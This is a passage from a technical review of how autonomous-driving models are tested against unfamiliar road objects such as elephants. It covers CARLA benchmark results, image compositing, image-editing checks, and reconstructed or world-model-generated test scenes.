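|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
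| Rule-based expert | True object positions | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The success rate of the learned models fell by 22.8% on average in relative terms, or 15 percentage points, from 63% to 48%.

The weaker models' relative drops are hard to interpret. Orion's was the smallest, but it failed nearly half the familiar routes, so its score had less room to fall. UniAD's score for steering around obstacles rose by 84% on the unfamiliar routes, from about 7 to 13 out of 100. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore focused on the four models with the best results on familiar routes.

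The next table gives those models' scores on unfamiliar routes. Each score is the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate, and the last column is the average change from the familiar routes:

| Type of scene | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a harmless distraction | 82 | 87 | 94 | 83 | −4% |
| Slow down or stop for something unfamiliar | 71 | 71 | 77 | 87 | −7% |
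| Steer around something unfamiliar | 41 | 46 | 40 | 36 | −34% |
| Do something rarely seen in training, such as wait at a blocked road | 43 | 31 | 47 | 37 | −54% |

### Objects that block the way

The models did badly when an unfamiliar object stood in their lane. TransFuser++ scored 22.8 out of 100 in these scenes, and the other three scored between 11 and 12. Many of the objects came from the same source as CARLA's standard ones, so Gerstenecker and colleagues doubt that a different visual style explains the failures.

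Changes to a construction site gave clearer evidence of shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at the standard site and 0 when the researchers removed the cones and left only the large warning sign. Removing the sign lowered TransFuser++'s score from 33 to 0 and SimLingo's from 76 to 56.

All four models' scores fell from about 100 to 0 when a wall blocked the road. In four of the five scenes, the wall carried a large photograph of a road, and SimLingo planned a path into the picture. The photographs cannot fully explain the failures, because every model also failed the scene without one. TransFuser++ failed even though it has lidar, which would record a flat surface whatever picture was on it.

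The animal scenes are the closest to the elephant test. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ were more likely to respond correctly to animals with human-like legs, such as deer and zebras, than to compact ones such as pigs and crocodiles, which they often misclassified or ignored. HiP-AD tended to put its bounding box around the legs. Landymore's *Mowing Down Simulated Elephants Could Help Self-Driving Cars Prepare For the Chaos* describes a video of a simulated car veering into an elephant. This suggests that size alone does not guarantee a safe response, though one video doesn't show how often this happens.

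VLAs may also describe the scene wrongly. When pedestrians walked along the road ahead, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs. These wrong descriptions may not have caused the crashes. Ling and colleagues compared SimLingo's driving with and without its written output on a different set of CARLA routes. The text improved the driving on 14.5% of routes, made it worse on 23.6% and had no clear effect on the rest.

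### Objects that do not block the way

Five of the 17 classes are harmless distractions, the easiest category overall: construction beside the car's lane, construction in the opposite lane, obstacles the car can pass without leaving its lane, crowds on the sidewalk, and printed pictures of a child or a red light.

The scene with construction beside the lane is hard to interpret because Gerstenecker and colleagues place the site in an adjacent lane in their main text but outside the road, on the right, in their supplement. A car has more reason to slow down beside an obstructed lane than beside construction off the road. The class with construction in the opposite lane matches the adjacent-lane test more clearly.

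PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop in this category, 13.7%. It swerved around the construction site and also swerved widely around a single mailbox on the centre line, although there was room to pass in its own lane. Such a swerve could take the car into other traffic.

Gerstenecker and colleagues think PlanT 2.0 swerved because the mailbox stood where a traffic cone would at one of CARLA's construction sites. They had already found in open-loop tests that the model was sensitive to cones. That sensitivity and the model's failure at the site without cones are good evidence of a shortcut. The model changed lane for a small object in a familiar position but drove on when large, less familiar objects blocked its lane.

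SimLingo, which slowed beside the construction site but usually stayed in its lane, lost 5.9%. The 10% average slowdown of both models in these scenes could come from very different driving. On a 219-metre route at 40 km/h, a 10% drop adds about 2.2 seconds. A car would lose that much time by driving at 36 km/h throughout, which no passenger would notice, or by braking at 6 m/s² to 9 km/h and then speeding up again at 2 m/s², which could cause a rear-end collision. The tester needs the speed at each moment to tell the two apart.

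The other two models' scores hardly changed. TransFuser++'s fell by 2.2%, and HiP-AD's rose by 4.1%. A harmless distraction is unlikely to make a model drive better, so changes of a few percent are probably due to chance.

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that avoiding overreaction is much easier for models than producing new behaviour. That may be true, but a model can also pass the scenes with harmless distractions by failing to detect the object. TransFuser++ had the best score in those scenes, 94, but scored only 23 when unfamiliar obstacles stood in its lane, so it probably failed to detect some of the harmless objects too.

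Fail2Drive cannot settle this because its pairs compare unfamiliar scenes with familiar ones, not a harmless version of an object with a dangerous one. The toolbox makes the second comparison possible because testers can place any CARLA asset at any position and angle. They could put the same boat beside the lane in one run and across it in the next.

### Does the kind of object matter?

Bulat and colleagues tested this more directly by placing 14 different objects, one at a time, so that each reached half a metre into the lane and left about 8 metres of free road. The objects included a mailbox, a trampoline, a playground slide and a plastic chair. Because the distances were fixed, any difference in the driving had to come from the object or from chance.

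Four of the six agents tested, including SimLingo and TransFuser++, passed every object cleanly. TFv6, a newer model related to TransFuser++, passed 12 objects in every run. But it stopped and did not pass the vending machine in two of three runs, and did the same with the plastic chair. BridgeDrive, another recent model, waited too long before passing the vending machine in two of three runs.

TFv6 stopped in four of 42 runs, and all four stops were for the same two objects. If the stops were random, there would be about a 1% chance that they involved at most two objects. But three runs per object is very few, and Bulat and colleagues say more runs are needed to confirm the effect.

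TFv6 had more trouble with a group of objects. The researchers placed a vending machine and two waste bins at the edge of an otherwise open road and moved them further into the lane from scene to scene. TFv6 stopped in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing reached into the lane. In the scene where the objects reached furthest, it passed every time. It seems to have reacted to the clutter rather than to the space the objects took up.

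Bulat and colleagues name TFv6 and BridgeDrive as the two best agents on Fail2Drive, so even a model that leads the benchmark can stop for objects that are not in its way.

The amount of free road also affected the results. SimLingo passed the vending machine in all three runs with 8 metres of free road, but hit it in all 36 runs in the scenes that left at least 2.32 metres. The machine reached about as far into the lane in both cases. A tester comparing an elephant with a parked truck should therefore match the free space on the other side of the ego vehicle as well as the gap to the object.

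TransFuser++ was more cautious in those narrow scenes. It passed cleanly in eight runs, stopped in 25 and touched the machine in three. The expert hit the machine every time but had a higher average driving score, 63.5 compared with 50.8, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the expert.

To correct for this, Bulat and colleagues propose a measure called decision accuracy. It is the average of two rates: how often the car passes cleanly when it should go, and how often it stops when it should not go. A car that always stops scores 0.5. TFv6 scored 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although BridgeDrive's driving score was close to TFv6's. The measure suits the adjacent-lane test well, but these scores are weak evidence of how the systems handle unfamiliar objects, because they come from a gap between two parked cars and from left turns across oncoming traffic.

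### Later results on Fail2Drive

Newer models have scored higher. *Expand-and-Prune* (Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues, 2026) tested BridgeDrive, which considers several possible paths at each step and picks one. BridgeDrive succeeded on 95% of the familiar routes and 73% of the unfamiliar ones, well above TransFuser++'s 61.1%. When the researchers let it reconsider good paths from the previous step and discard weak ones sooner, its success rates rose to 98% and 78%.

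*RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports results for a version of SimLingo given extra training on dangerous situations from its own simulated driving. Its success rate on unfamiliar routes was 66%, compared with 55% for the original. It also slowed and stopped at fully blocked roads, where the original often kept going and hit the obstacle.

The gap between familiar and unfamiliar routes has closed much less than the scores suggest. BridgeDrive's relative drop was 23%, almost the same as the average for the first seven models, and the improved version's was 20%. The retrained SimLingo did better, with a drop of 17.5%, down from 30.6% before retraining. These overall figures don't show whether the models also became less likely to brake or swerve for harmless objects.

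### What carries over to real roads

All these results come from simulation, and Gerstenecker and colleagues describe CARLA's images as only pseudo-realistic. They argue that pairing the routes reduces this problem because both routes in a pair look equally artificial. A drop in performance from one to the other should then be due to the unfamiliar situation rather than the graphics.

Pairing cannot remove a flaw in the unfamiliar object itself. If the simulated elephant has a crude collision shape or an unnatural walk, only one half of the pair contains the flaw, and the result will look like a failure to handle elephants. This is another reason to check the asset carefully.

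Their claim that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on the road is most convincing for models trained in CARLA. If a model swerves for a mailbox in the simulator it trained in, there is little reason to think it has a general understanding of obstacles. The claim is weaker for a commercial system trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA only because the simulated images differ from those recordings. Testing such a system requires scenes that look more like its own camera data.

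## Inserting the object into recorded camera images

A tester can create such scenes by adding the object to camera images from a real drive. The rest of each image, including the road surface and parked cars, stays as recorded.

Driving models tend to do badly on images unlike those they learned from. *PCLA-Bridge* (2026), a framework for running models trained in the CARLA simulator outside it, notes that models with top CARLA scores still transfer poorly to reality. In *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Yang, Huang and colleagues gave SimLingo, a model trained in CARLA, real photographs of streets with pedestrians. It planned to drive more than twice as far as the human drivers had. When a pedestrian clearly changed its plan, the new plan was closer to the pedestrian in 32 scenes and farther away in 13.

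Models trained on real recordings may have the reverse problem in CARLA, which edited recordings largely avoid.

### Rendering the object into the scene

Compositing means rendering a 3D model of the object separately and then blending it into the photograph. Theodoridis and colleagues built ReactBench-AD this way, in roughly seven steps:

1. **Choose the spot.** They looked up where the front bumper of the recorded car was 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later and put the object there. A model that keeps driving as the human did will therefore hit it.
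2. **Check that the spot is free.** They rejected it if the lidar had recorded five or more points in the space the object would fill, ignoring anything within 15 cm of the ground.
3. **Find the ground.** They fitted a flat surface to the lidar points within 4 metres, so that the object would neither float nor sink.
4. **Render the object.** The software drew it once for each camera and each past frame, using the camera's calibration, meaning its measured position, direction and lens distortion. A walking pedestrian was at a different point in their stride in each frame.
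5. **Add light and shadow.** The colour of the light came from the sky in the photograph, and the software added a soft shadow where the object touched the road.
6. **Hide the covered parts.** A depth map, scaled to match the lidar, showed which parts of the object were behind something closer to the camera.
7. **Blend the object in.** The software matched the blur, noise and colour of the photograph, then confirmed that no pixel outside the object and its shadow had changed.

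The researchers used 3,228 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real drives, and 1,045 from a dataset published by NVIDIA. They added a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian and a stationary car separately to each scene, at each of the four warning times, which produced 51,276 edited scenes.

### How the models reacted

Theodoridis and colleagues tested four VLAs and two models built on video-generation networks, DriveWAM and SimWAM. The table gives the percentage of safe plans with two seconds of warning, the easiest case. A plan was safe if it caused no collision and, in NAVSIM, also stayed on the drivable road:

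| Model | Recordings | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NVIDIA | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Alpamayo 2 | NVIDIA | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 14.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 18.9% | 23.5% | 32.6% |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |
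| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

Even in the best case, 62% of the plans were unsafe, although two seconds is enough for a gentle stop at these speeds if the car reacts at once.

The two Alpamayo models did react. When the standing pedestrian was inserted into NVIDIA's recordings, only about 2% of the models' plans would have been safe if they had not seen the pedestrian. Their NAVSIM results are harder to interpret because those recordings lack some of the cameras the models normally use and have frames five times as far apart.

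The other four models barely reacted. When their plans still ended in a collision, adding the object to the images lowered the average contact speed by less than 2 km/h. When the researchers inserted a crossing pedestrian, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average. This figure may understate how often AutoVLA barely reacted, because its released code and its paper specify different side cameras. With the cameras named in the paper, the figure was 61.4%.

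Pedestrians and cars are familiar objects, so the results suggest an upper limit on how well the models would respond to strange ones. A model that drives into a pedestrian is unlikely to respond dependably to an elephant, but the results do not measure that response. Size might help, since an elephant is much larger than a pedestrian and the models in NAVSIM reacted more to cars than to people.

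The results also give no measure of false reactions, because every inserted object was in the car's way.

Theodoridis and colleagues ran one smaller test with less familiar objects, placing a camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep in the path in 291 scenes. An early version of ReCogDrive, trained only to imitate human drivers, produced just 0.1 percentage points more safe plans when the animal was visible. The gain was only 0.5 points with pedestrians and cars. Because this version barely reacted even to familiar objects, the test could show little about whether unfamiliar ones weaken the reaction.

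### Asking an image-editing model for the hazard

Compositing needs a 3D model, calibrated cameras and usually lidar. An image-editing model needs only a photograph and an instruction such as "add an elephant standing in the left lane". Image editing makes unusual objects much easier to obtain, but gives the tester less control over the result.

Luo and colleagues used this approach for ExceptionDrive, starting with 850 scenes from nuScenes, a public dataset of recorded drives. They combined every scene with each of their 21 tasks, then used a network trained on images and text to select the combinations that made sense, which left 3,446 of the 17,850. For each of these, the network also selected the camera views to edit, set the hazard's position and generated a separate instruction for each view.

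After the editing model changed the images, another automated review checked that the hazard was correct, plausible and consistent between cameras. This left 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. The researchers inspected 168 approved pairs themselves and accepted 163. If the rest are similar, about 95 of the approved pairs are faulty.

The tasks fall into six families:

| Family | Share of pairs |
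|---|---|
| Sudden emergence | 25.6% |
| Bypass and gap conflict | 25.0% |
| Lane blockage | 19.8% |
| Road-surface hazard | 17.0% |
| Intersection conflict | 9.1% |
| Signal and rule conflict | 3.6% |

Luo and colleagues argue that risk depends on where a hazard is and what the car can do about it, so a car may have to stop for a vehicle in one place but go around the same vehicle in another. That is a sensible way to organise a planning test, but no family is defined by how strange the object is, so the effect of strangeness goes unmeasured. The bypass and gap conflict family is closest to the adjacent-lane test because it concerns whether there is enough room to pass, but it still consists of hazards that require a response.

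All seven planners did badly. The share of plans that entered the hazard region ranged from 78% for ST-P3 to 92% for DrivoR. The best planner scored only 21 out of 100 for keeping the required distance.

These figures show that the plans were unsafe, but not how much the planners reacted to the hazards. Luo and colleagues do not report how often the plans for the unedited scenes would have entered the same regions, so there is no baseline for comparison. The distance scores also varied little between families; Impromptu VLA, for example, scored between 18 and 20 in all six. A planner could produce that pattern by mostly ignoring the hazards or by reacting equally badly to all of them.

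### Checking the edited images

A model that receives several camera views may get conflicting information if the object appears in only one of them but should be visible in others. Compositing largely avoids this because the software renders every view from the same 3D position. ExceptionDrive relies on the written instructions and the later review instead of a geometric step. The simplest precaution is to use only scenes where the object falls within a single camera's view, as Yang and colleagues did when they edited pedestrians out of photographs.

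Past frames can conflict in the same way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes a test that adds hazards such as fires and fallen cyclists to the front camera image in 66 scenes. The researchers chose hazards that could plausibly have appeared within the model's two seconds of history. An elephant can't appear on an open road between one frame and the next, so the tester should add it to every past frame or test only models that use a single frame.

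**Wrong scale.** An editing model may draw an elephant of the wrong size for its distance. On a flat road with a level camera, the tester can check this from the image alone:

$$\frac{h}{y} = \frac{H}{C}$$

Here $h$ is the elephant's height in the image and $y$ is how far its feet are below the horizon, both in pixels. $H$ is the elephant's real height and $C$ is the camera's height above the road. If the camera is 1.5 metres high and the elephant is 3 metres tall, $h$ should be twice $y$, however far away the elephant is. If $h$ is 120 pixels and $y$ is 80, the elephant is only 2.25 metres tall.

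The object's position is a harder problem, because the tester sets it in metres when compositing but has to estimate it from the picture after an image edit. Suppose the camera has a focal length of 1,600 pixels and the elephant's feet are 80 pixels below the horizon, which puts it 30 metres away. An error of five pixels changes the estimate to 32 metres. For an elephant in the middle of the adjacent lane, it also shifts the estimated sideways position by 23 cm, nearly as much as the 25-cm steps suggested earlier for testing the airplane's wing. Image editing is therefore a poor choice when the correct response depends on the gap.

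**Changes elsewhere in the image.** *SparseWAM* (2026), which used an editing model to add and remove road users, warns that such edits can fail silently, for example by altering other vehicles or the road layout. Two people checked every image and rejected 1.82% of the first attempts.

Changes in brightness are easier to miss and can affect the driving. Yang and colleagues darkened and tinted photographs to imitate night, and this changed each driving model's plan more than twice as much as removing a pedestrian did. An editing model would normally change the light much less, but the driving models reacted so weakly to pedestrians that even a small shift could distort the comparison between the original and edited images. The tester can subtract the original image from the edited one to reveal unintended changes, then copy the original pixels back everywhere except on the object and its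 shadow.

A model may brake for an editing artefact, such as a blurred edge or a strange patch of colour, instead of the inserted object. Yang and colleagues estimated this effect by pasting patches from their editing software onto empty road. The patches had 5% to 17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. A parked truck rendered with the same software is a good control for an inserted elephant, because both images then contain similar artefacts.

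Conversely, a model may ignore an object because it looks fake. An ordinary object detector found the inserted object in 99.3% of the ReactBench-AD images in which it was visible to the front camera. Many such detectors are trained on COCO, an image dataset with classes for airplanes, boats, elephants and trains, so the same check would work for every object in the sample except the robot. But the check shows only that a detector can recognise the object, not that the object looks real.

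Theodoridis and colleagues therefore also ran a test without inserted objects, using 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead. They changed only the speed reported to the model, so that the car seemed about to hit the vehicle. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM produced no safe plans with a second or less of warning, and at most 1% with 1.5 seconds. With two seconds, 23% to 29% of their plans were safe, far more than with the inserted cars. The artificial look of the inserted cars might explain part of that difference, but the reported speeds were also low, typically 12 km/h.

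The results of Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion, because the pedestrians in their original photographs were real. They looked at 53 cases in which a model's plan would have passed within a metre of the pedestrian if the model had not seen them. Seeing the pedestrian made the model clearly avoid them in only one of these cases.

If the tester adds an elephant to the camera images but not to the lidar data, the laser beams seem to pass through it. None of the six models in ReactBench-AD uses lidar, so the problem did not arise there. When Yang and colleagues removed a pedestrian, they also deleted the lidar points inside the pedestrian's 3D box for the one lidar model they tested.

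Adding an object, such as an elephant, takes more work because the tester has to calculate where each lidar beam would hit it, add a point there and delete the point the beam originally recorded behind it. This requires a 3D model of the object, so an image-editing model alone cannot produce a fair test of a system that uses lidar.

### Moving the method to the adjacent lane

The compositing method needs several changes before it suits an elephant or an airplane beside the car's path. One starting point is the set of harmless scenes that Theodoridis and colleagues also made for a retraining experiment. They shifted each object 4 metres sideways from the recorded path and required it to stay at least 1 metre from the car.

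To place an object in the adjacent lane, a tester should measure from the lane lines rather than from the car, because the recorded driver may not have kept to the middle of the lane. This is easy with NAVSIM, which includes a road map, but NVIDIA's dataset does not include one.

An elephant fits in the adjacent lane, but a Cessna Skyhawk shifted 4 metres sideways would still have a wing across the car's path. To keep the wingtip 1 metre from a 2-metre-wide car, the airplane's centre has to be 7.5 metres from the centre of the path.

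The check for free space also has to change. A single box around the whole Skyhawk covers about 91 square metres and would contain a tree, sign or parked car on most city streets, so the software would reject nearly every scene. Separate boxes for the fuselage, wings and tail would let the wing pass over a low barrier. The software should fit the flat surface to the road under the wheels, because the ground under the wingtips may slope away.

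The 3D model can come from a library or from software that generates one from text. *R3D2* (2025) shows that generated objects can be placed in reconstructed driving scenes, and suggests using them for things that recordings rarely or never contain. The tester still has to correct the model's dimensions.

*SCPainter* (2025) notes that 3D objects placed in recorded scenes tend to lack realistic light and shadow, and ReactBench-AD leaves out the long shadows cast by direct sunlight. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 3-metre elephant casts a shadow 5.2 metres long. If the shadow points towards the car, it can cross the 1-metre gap and the whole ego lane. A model might react to the shadow, or to its absence if it is left out. Using recordings made under an overcast sky avoids this problem.

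A large object may also extend beyond one camera's view. Suppose the airplane stands 7.5 metres to the side and 11 metres ahead, about one second away at 40 km/h. A front camera with a 60-degree field of view would record less than half of the wing and none of the fuselage's centre line. A model that uses only this camera would receive an image showing little more of the airplane than a piece of metal in the air.

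A model's ability to detect that an elephant is walking depends on the number and spacing of the frames it receives. At 1.5 metres a second, the elephant moves 75 cm between NAVSIM frames, which are half a second apart. The Alpamayo models normally receive four frames covering 0.3 seconds, during which the elephant moves only 45 cm. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM receive a single image, so they can judge the elephant's movement only from its posture.

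The other traffic in a recording will not react to the elephant, so a recorded car may drive straight through it. The tester should choose scenes in which the adjacent lane stays empty throughout the past frames and the planned four seconds. Finding these scenes may take some manual work. Automatically keeping inserted objects on the road and clear of other road users as they move is an open problem, according to *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025).

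Three edited versions of each scene are enough to separate the main explanations for a change in the plan:

| Edited scene | Compare it with | A change in the plan suggests a reaction to |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in the adjacent lane | The original recording | Any large object there, or the editing |
| Elephant in the adjacent lane | Truck in the adjacent lane | The kind of object |
| Elephant in the ego lane | Elephant in the adjacent lane | The object's position |

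If the last comparison shows no change, the model either ignores the elephant or treats it as an obstacle wherever it stands. Comparing both plans with the plan for the original recording shows which it does.

### Reactions that come late

All of these tests are open-loop, so they can fail a model that would have stopped in time. Suppose an elephant blocks the ego lane 22 metres ahead of a car travelling at 40 km/h. The model's first plan brakes at 1.5 m/s², and an open-loop test records a collision at 27 km/h. In a moving car, the model would make a new plan every half second. If each new plan braked 1.5 m/s² harder, up to 6 m/s², the car would stop more than 4 metres short of the elephant.

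The results at the four warning times in ReactBench-AD suggest that a model that does nothing at first is unlikely to respond safely later. With a standing pedestrian in NVIDIA's recordings, 38% of Alpamayo 1.5's plans were safe with two seconds of warning, 22% with 1.5 seconds and 5% with one second. But these plans all start at the human driver's speed, whereas a car that had already begun to brake would be going slower.

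A tester can fix the object at one place on the road and have the model make a new plan at every frame of the recording. This shows when the model first reacts to the object, but not whether the car would stop in time, because the camera keeps approaching the object at the speed of the original drive regardless of the model's plan.

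## Staging the test in reconstructed or generated scenes

To find out whether the car would stop in time, the tester needs realistic images that change as the car slows down or turns. Software can rebuild a recorded street in 3D, add an elephant and draw the scene from wherever the car goes. Alternatively, a world model can generate each new frame from the previous ones.

### Rebuilding a street from a recording

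A common way to rebuild the street is 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs called Gaussians. Cao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asset Harvester*, describe each Gaussian by the position of its centre, its size and orientation, its opacity, and a colour that can change with the viewing direction. To draw an image, the software projects the Gaussians onto the camera's view and blends those that cover each pixel, starting with the nearest:

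$$C = \sum_i c_i \alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - \alpha_j)$$

Here $C$ is the colour of the pixel, $c_i$ is the colour of Gaussian $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the share of light it blocks at that pixel. If a grey Gaussian on the elephant blocks 80% of the light and a green one in the hedge behind it blocks the rest, the pixel is 80% grey and 20% green.

The software builds the scene by drawing it from each recorded camera position, comparing the result with the photograph taken there, and adjusting the Gaussians to reduce the difference. After many rounds, it can draw the street from positions the recording car never occupied.

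The reconstruction contains only what the cameras recorded. If the car passed a parked van on its left, the van's far side is missing. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* lists blur, ghosting, gaps and floating shapes as typical faults when the simulated camera leaves the recorded route. If the car swerves to avoid the elephant instead of just braking, it leaves that route, and the images get worse just when the tester most wants to trust them. Anything the car does after a wide swerve may be a reaction to these faults.

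### Adding the object to the street

Objects cut out of a recording have the same problem as the street. When *R3D2*, a study of how to insert objects realistically, rotated recorded vehicles and other road users by 180 degrees, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) in crops around them rose from 9 to 83. FID measures realism by comparing the statistics of two sets of images, and lower values mean more realistic images.

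The turn degraded complete 3D models much less, with a rise from 30 to 41, but they looked out of place at every angle because their lighting and shadows did not match the scene.

The R3D2 network adds the missing light and shadows. To train it, the researchers rebuilt about 300 drives from a public Waymo dataset and replaced each moving road user with a generated 3D copy. This produced pairs of images, one without proper shadows and one real photograph, and the network learned to turn the first into the second. With R3D2, the FID for the complete models fell to about 11, or 14 after the 180-degree turn. Complete models are therefore the better choice for tests that vary an object's heading.

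The researchers also inserted about 400 objects that another network had generated from text, and R3D2 improved their FID from 66 to 16. All of these objects were road vehicles, generated from prompts that combined eight types, such as "van" and "convertible", with various styles and colours. A rusty orange hatchback casts much the same shadow as any other car, so the result is weak evidence that R3D2 would light an elephant correctly.

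R3D2 sometimes changes an object's shape or position by mistake. This would matter a great deal for an airplane whose wingtip is 25 cm inside the ego lane, so the object's outline is worth comparing before and after processing. R3D2 also processes each frame separately, which can make the object flicker, so a parked truck used for comparison should go through the same process.

### Making the 3D model from a photograph

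A game engine's 3D model of an elephant may look wrong in a real street. Cao and colleagues at NVIDIA built a system that makes models from the photographs in driving logs. It cuts an object out of the photographs and keeps a few clear images of it from different angles. A generative network then produces 16 views from evenly spaced positions around the object, and another network converts them into Gaussians. The process takes about 6 seconds on an NVIDIA H100 processor.

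Few driving logs contain an elephant, so Cao and colleagues create unusual objects by first editing the photograph. For example, an image-editing model could replace a parked car with an elephant facing the same way, and the system would then turn the elephant into a 3D model. The researchers show examples of such objects but do not score them.

The nearest category in Asset Harvester's benchmark is "other objects", which includes construction machines, trailers and golf carts and makes up only 145 of the 3,716 objects. On a measure of likeness, Asset Harvester did worse in this category than SAM3D, a more general system for making 3D models from images, although it did better overall. GPT-5.2 also compared the two systems on 90 harder examples from the category and chose Asset Harvester's version 46% of the time, which is too close to half to show a difference with so few examples.

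The likeness measure cannot detect an object of the wrong size, because the researchers scale each rendering to match the photograph before they compare them. When an editing model turns a car into an elephant, the log still contains the car's dimensions, so the tester has to correct them. The tester also needs to check the side of the elephant that faces away from the camera, because the network generated it without an image of it.

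Moving objects take more work. Cao and colleagues animated their pedestrians by fitting a skeleton to each model, and an elephant would need one too. Without one, the elephant would slide across the lane line with its legs still, and a driving model would not get the visual cue of its first step.

The main advantage of this approach is that the object's position in the simulator is known. *Unraveling the Effects of Synthetic Data on End to End Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise combines separate Gaussian models of the background and the objects to control each object's position precisely. But Gaussians have no solid surface, so the tester still has to supply a collision shape, as in CARLA.

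Reconstructed scenes can also provide lidar data. SplatAD, the software that rebuilt the streets for R3D2, renders both camera images and lidar points, but the R3D2 network changes only the images.

### Benchmarks with realistic closed-loop scenes

Some of these benchmarks are very small. RealEngine has 21 safety tests with inserted road users, according to *Driving on Memory* (2026). A model that passed all 21 could still have a true failure rate of up to about 13%, at 95% confidence. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger set of 300 interactive scenes covering eight types of corner case.

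NavSafe-∞, another benchmark from 2026, has 280 safety-relevant events based on real driving logs. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) reports that the version of ReCogDrive trained only to imitate human drivers succeeded in 29% of them. Events from logs are unlikely to include an elephant, but parts of the design would suit a test with one. *AutoAgent0* (2026) says that each run begins with two seconds of replayed recording and that every model gets the same random seeds.

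NavSafe-∞ also divides the ego vehicle's speed by the speed of nearby traffic. In the adjacent-lane test, this ratio would fall if the car slowed for a harmless elephant while the traffic around it did not.

Tests with realistic images still need a comparison run. *Driving on Memory* tested MemoryDrivoR, a model that relies on memory instead of cameras, on a photorealistic benchmark called HUGSIM. The model scored 32.2%, compared with 36.4% for a similar model with cameras. If a car can score nearly as well without seeing the road, a good overall score is weak evidence of how it reacts to what it sees.

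Rendering the images in advance takes less computation. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* uses Gaussian splatting to prepare views from many positions, headings and speeds, then gives most weight to those closest to where the model would probably have gone. Its scores account for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop simulation scores, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. A tester could prepare views of the elephant from 30, 25 and 20 metres at several speeds, and check whether a model that has begun to slow down keeps slowing.

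### Generating the scene with a world model

A world model can generate an object without a 3D model of it. Waymo based its world model on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind that was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can generate animals that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

Engineers can control the simulation by changing how the ego vehicle drives, rearranging the road and the other road users, or describing a scene in words. Waymo used written descriptions for its most unusual scenes, such as those with the elephant and the tumbleweed.

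The model needed further training to turn what it had learned from 2D video into 3D lidar points like those from Waymo's own sensors. The announcement shows the elephant as a cloud of these points but gives no measure of their accuracy.

Some errors in generated lidar are easy to find. The points on the elephant should be at the distance that the camera image suggests, and there should be none on the ground directly behind it. The number of points on the elephant should roughly quadruple when the distance halves. With a 64-beam lidar, an elephant that returns about 200 points at 30 metres should return about 800 at 15 metres. The tester still needs a lidar recording of the real object to check whether elephant skin or polished metal would reflect the laser that way.

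Waymo can also convert ordinary video, such as dashcam footage, into a simulation with camera and lidar data. With footage of an escaped elephant like the one in Butte, the simulated elephant would move realistically without an animator. But a dashcam does not measure distance, so the lidar points would still be estimates.

### How OmniDreams keeps an object in the scene

NVIDIA has published much more detail about its own world model. OmniDreams began as a general video model, which NVIDIA then trained on about 21,000 hours of driving from 15 countries. It generates camera frames from four inputs:

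- the first camera image of the scene
- a text description of the weather, lighting and surroundings
- a map, redrawn for every frame, with lane lines, signs and a 3D box for each road user
- the frames it has just generated

A separate simulator, AlpaSim, moves the ego vehicle and the boxes. OmniDreams then turns the map into a realistic picture.

According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, painting an elephant into the first image often causes visual faults and inconsistent movement, because the image then conflicts with the map. The map has no box for the elephant, so it shows empty road where the image shows the animal.

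NVIDIA solved this by training another version of the model on incomplete maps. Software randomly removed the boxes of moving road users but kept those of parked vehicles. The training videos still showed the cars and pedestrians whose boxes were missing, so the model had to learn to continue their movement from the earlier frames. If the first image contains an elephant, this version can keep it in the scene and move it plausibly without a box. NVIDIA demonstrates this with pictures but does not report how often it works.

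The method could fail if another vehicle hides the elephant. To save computing time, OmniDreams uses only about the last second of video, plus the first image. The map still marks a hidden car with a box, but it has no box for the elephant, so after two seconds behind a van the elephant might reappear in the wrong place or not at all.

Image quality also declines during a run. NVIDIA compared 20-second generated videos with real ones using the Fréchet Video Distance, the video counterpart of FID. The score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, even after training meant to reduce the decline. It therefore helps to have the car meet the elephant near the start of the run.

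Timing can make the test unfair too. OmniDreams generates four-camera video in batches of 16 frames, or 0.53 seconds, and AlpaSim has to set the movement of the car and everything around it before each batch begins. If the elephant steps out just after a batch begins, the car cannot respond until the next one. With this delay, a car travelling at 40 km/h cannot stop in time if it has only one second of warning, so the tester should allow at least 1.5 seconds.

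### Scoring a collision with an object that has no box

A simulator can detect a collision only with an object in its own record of the scene. An elephant that exists only in the generated images is not in that record, so the car could drive through it and finish the run with no collision recorded.

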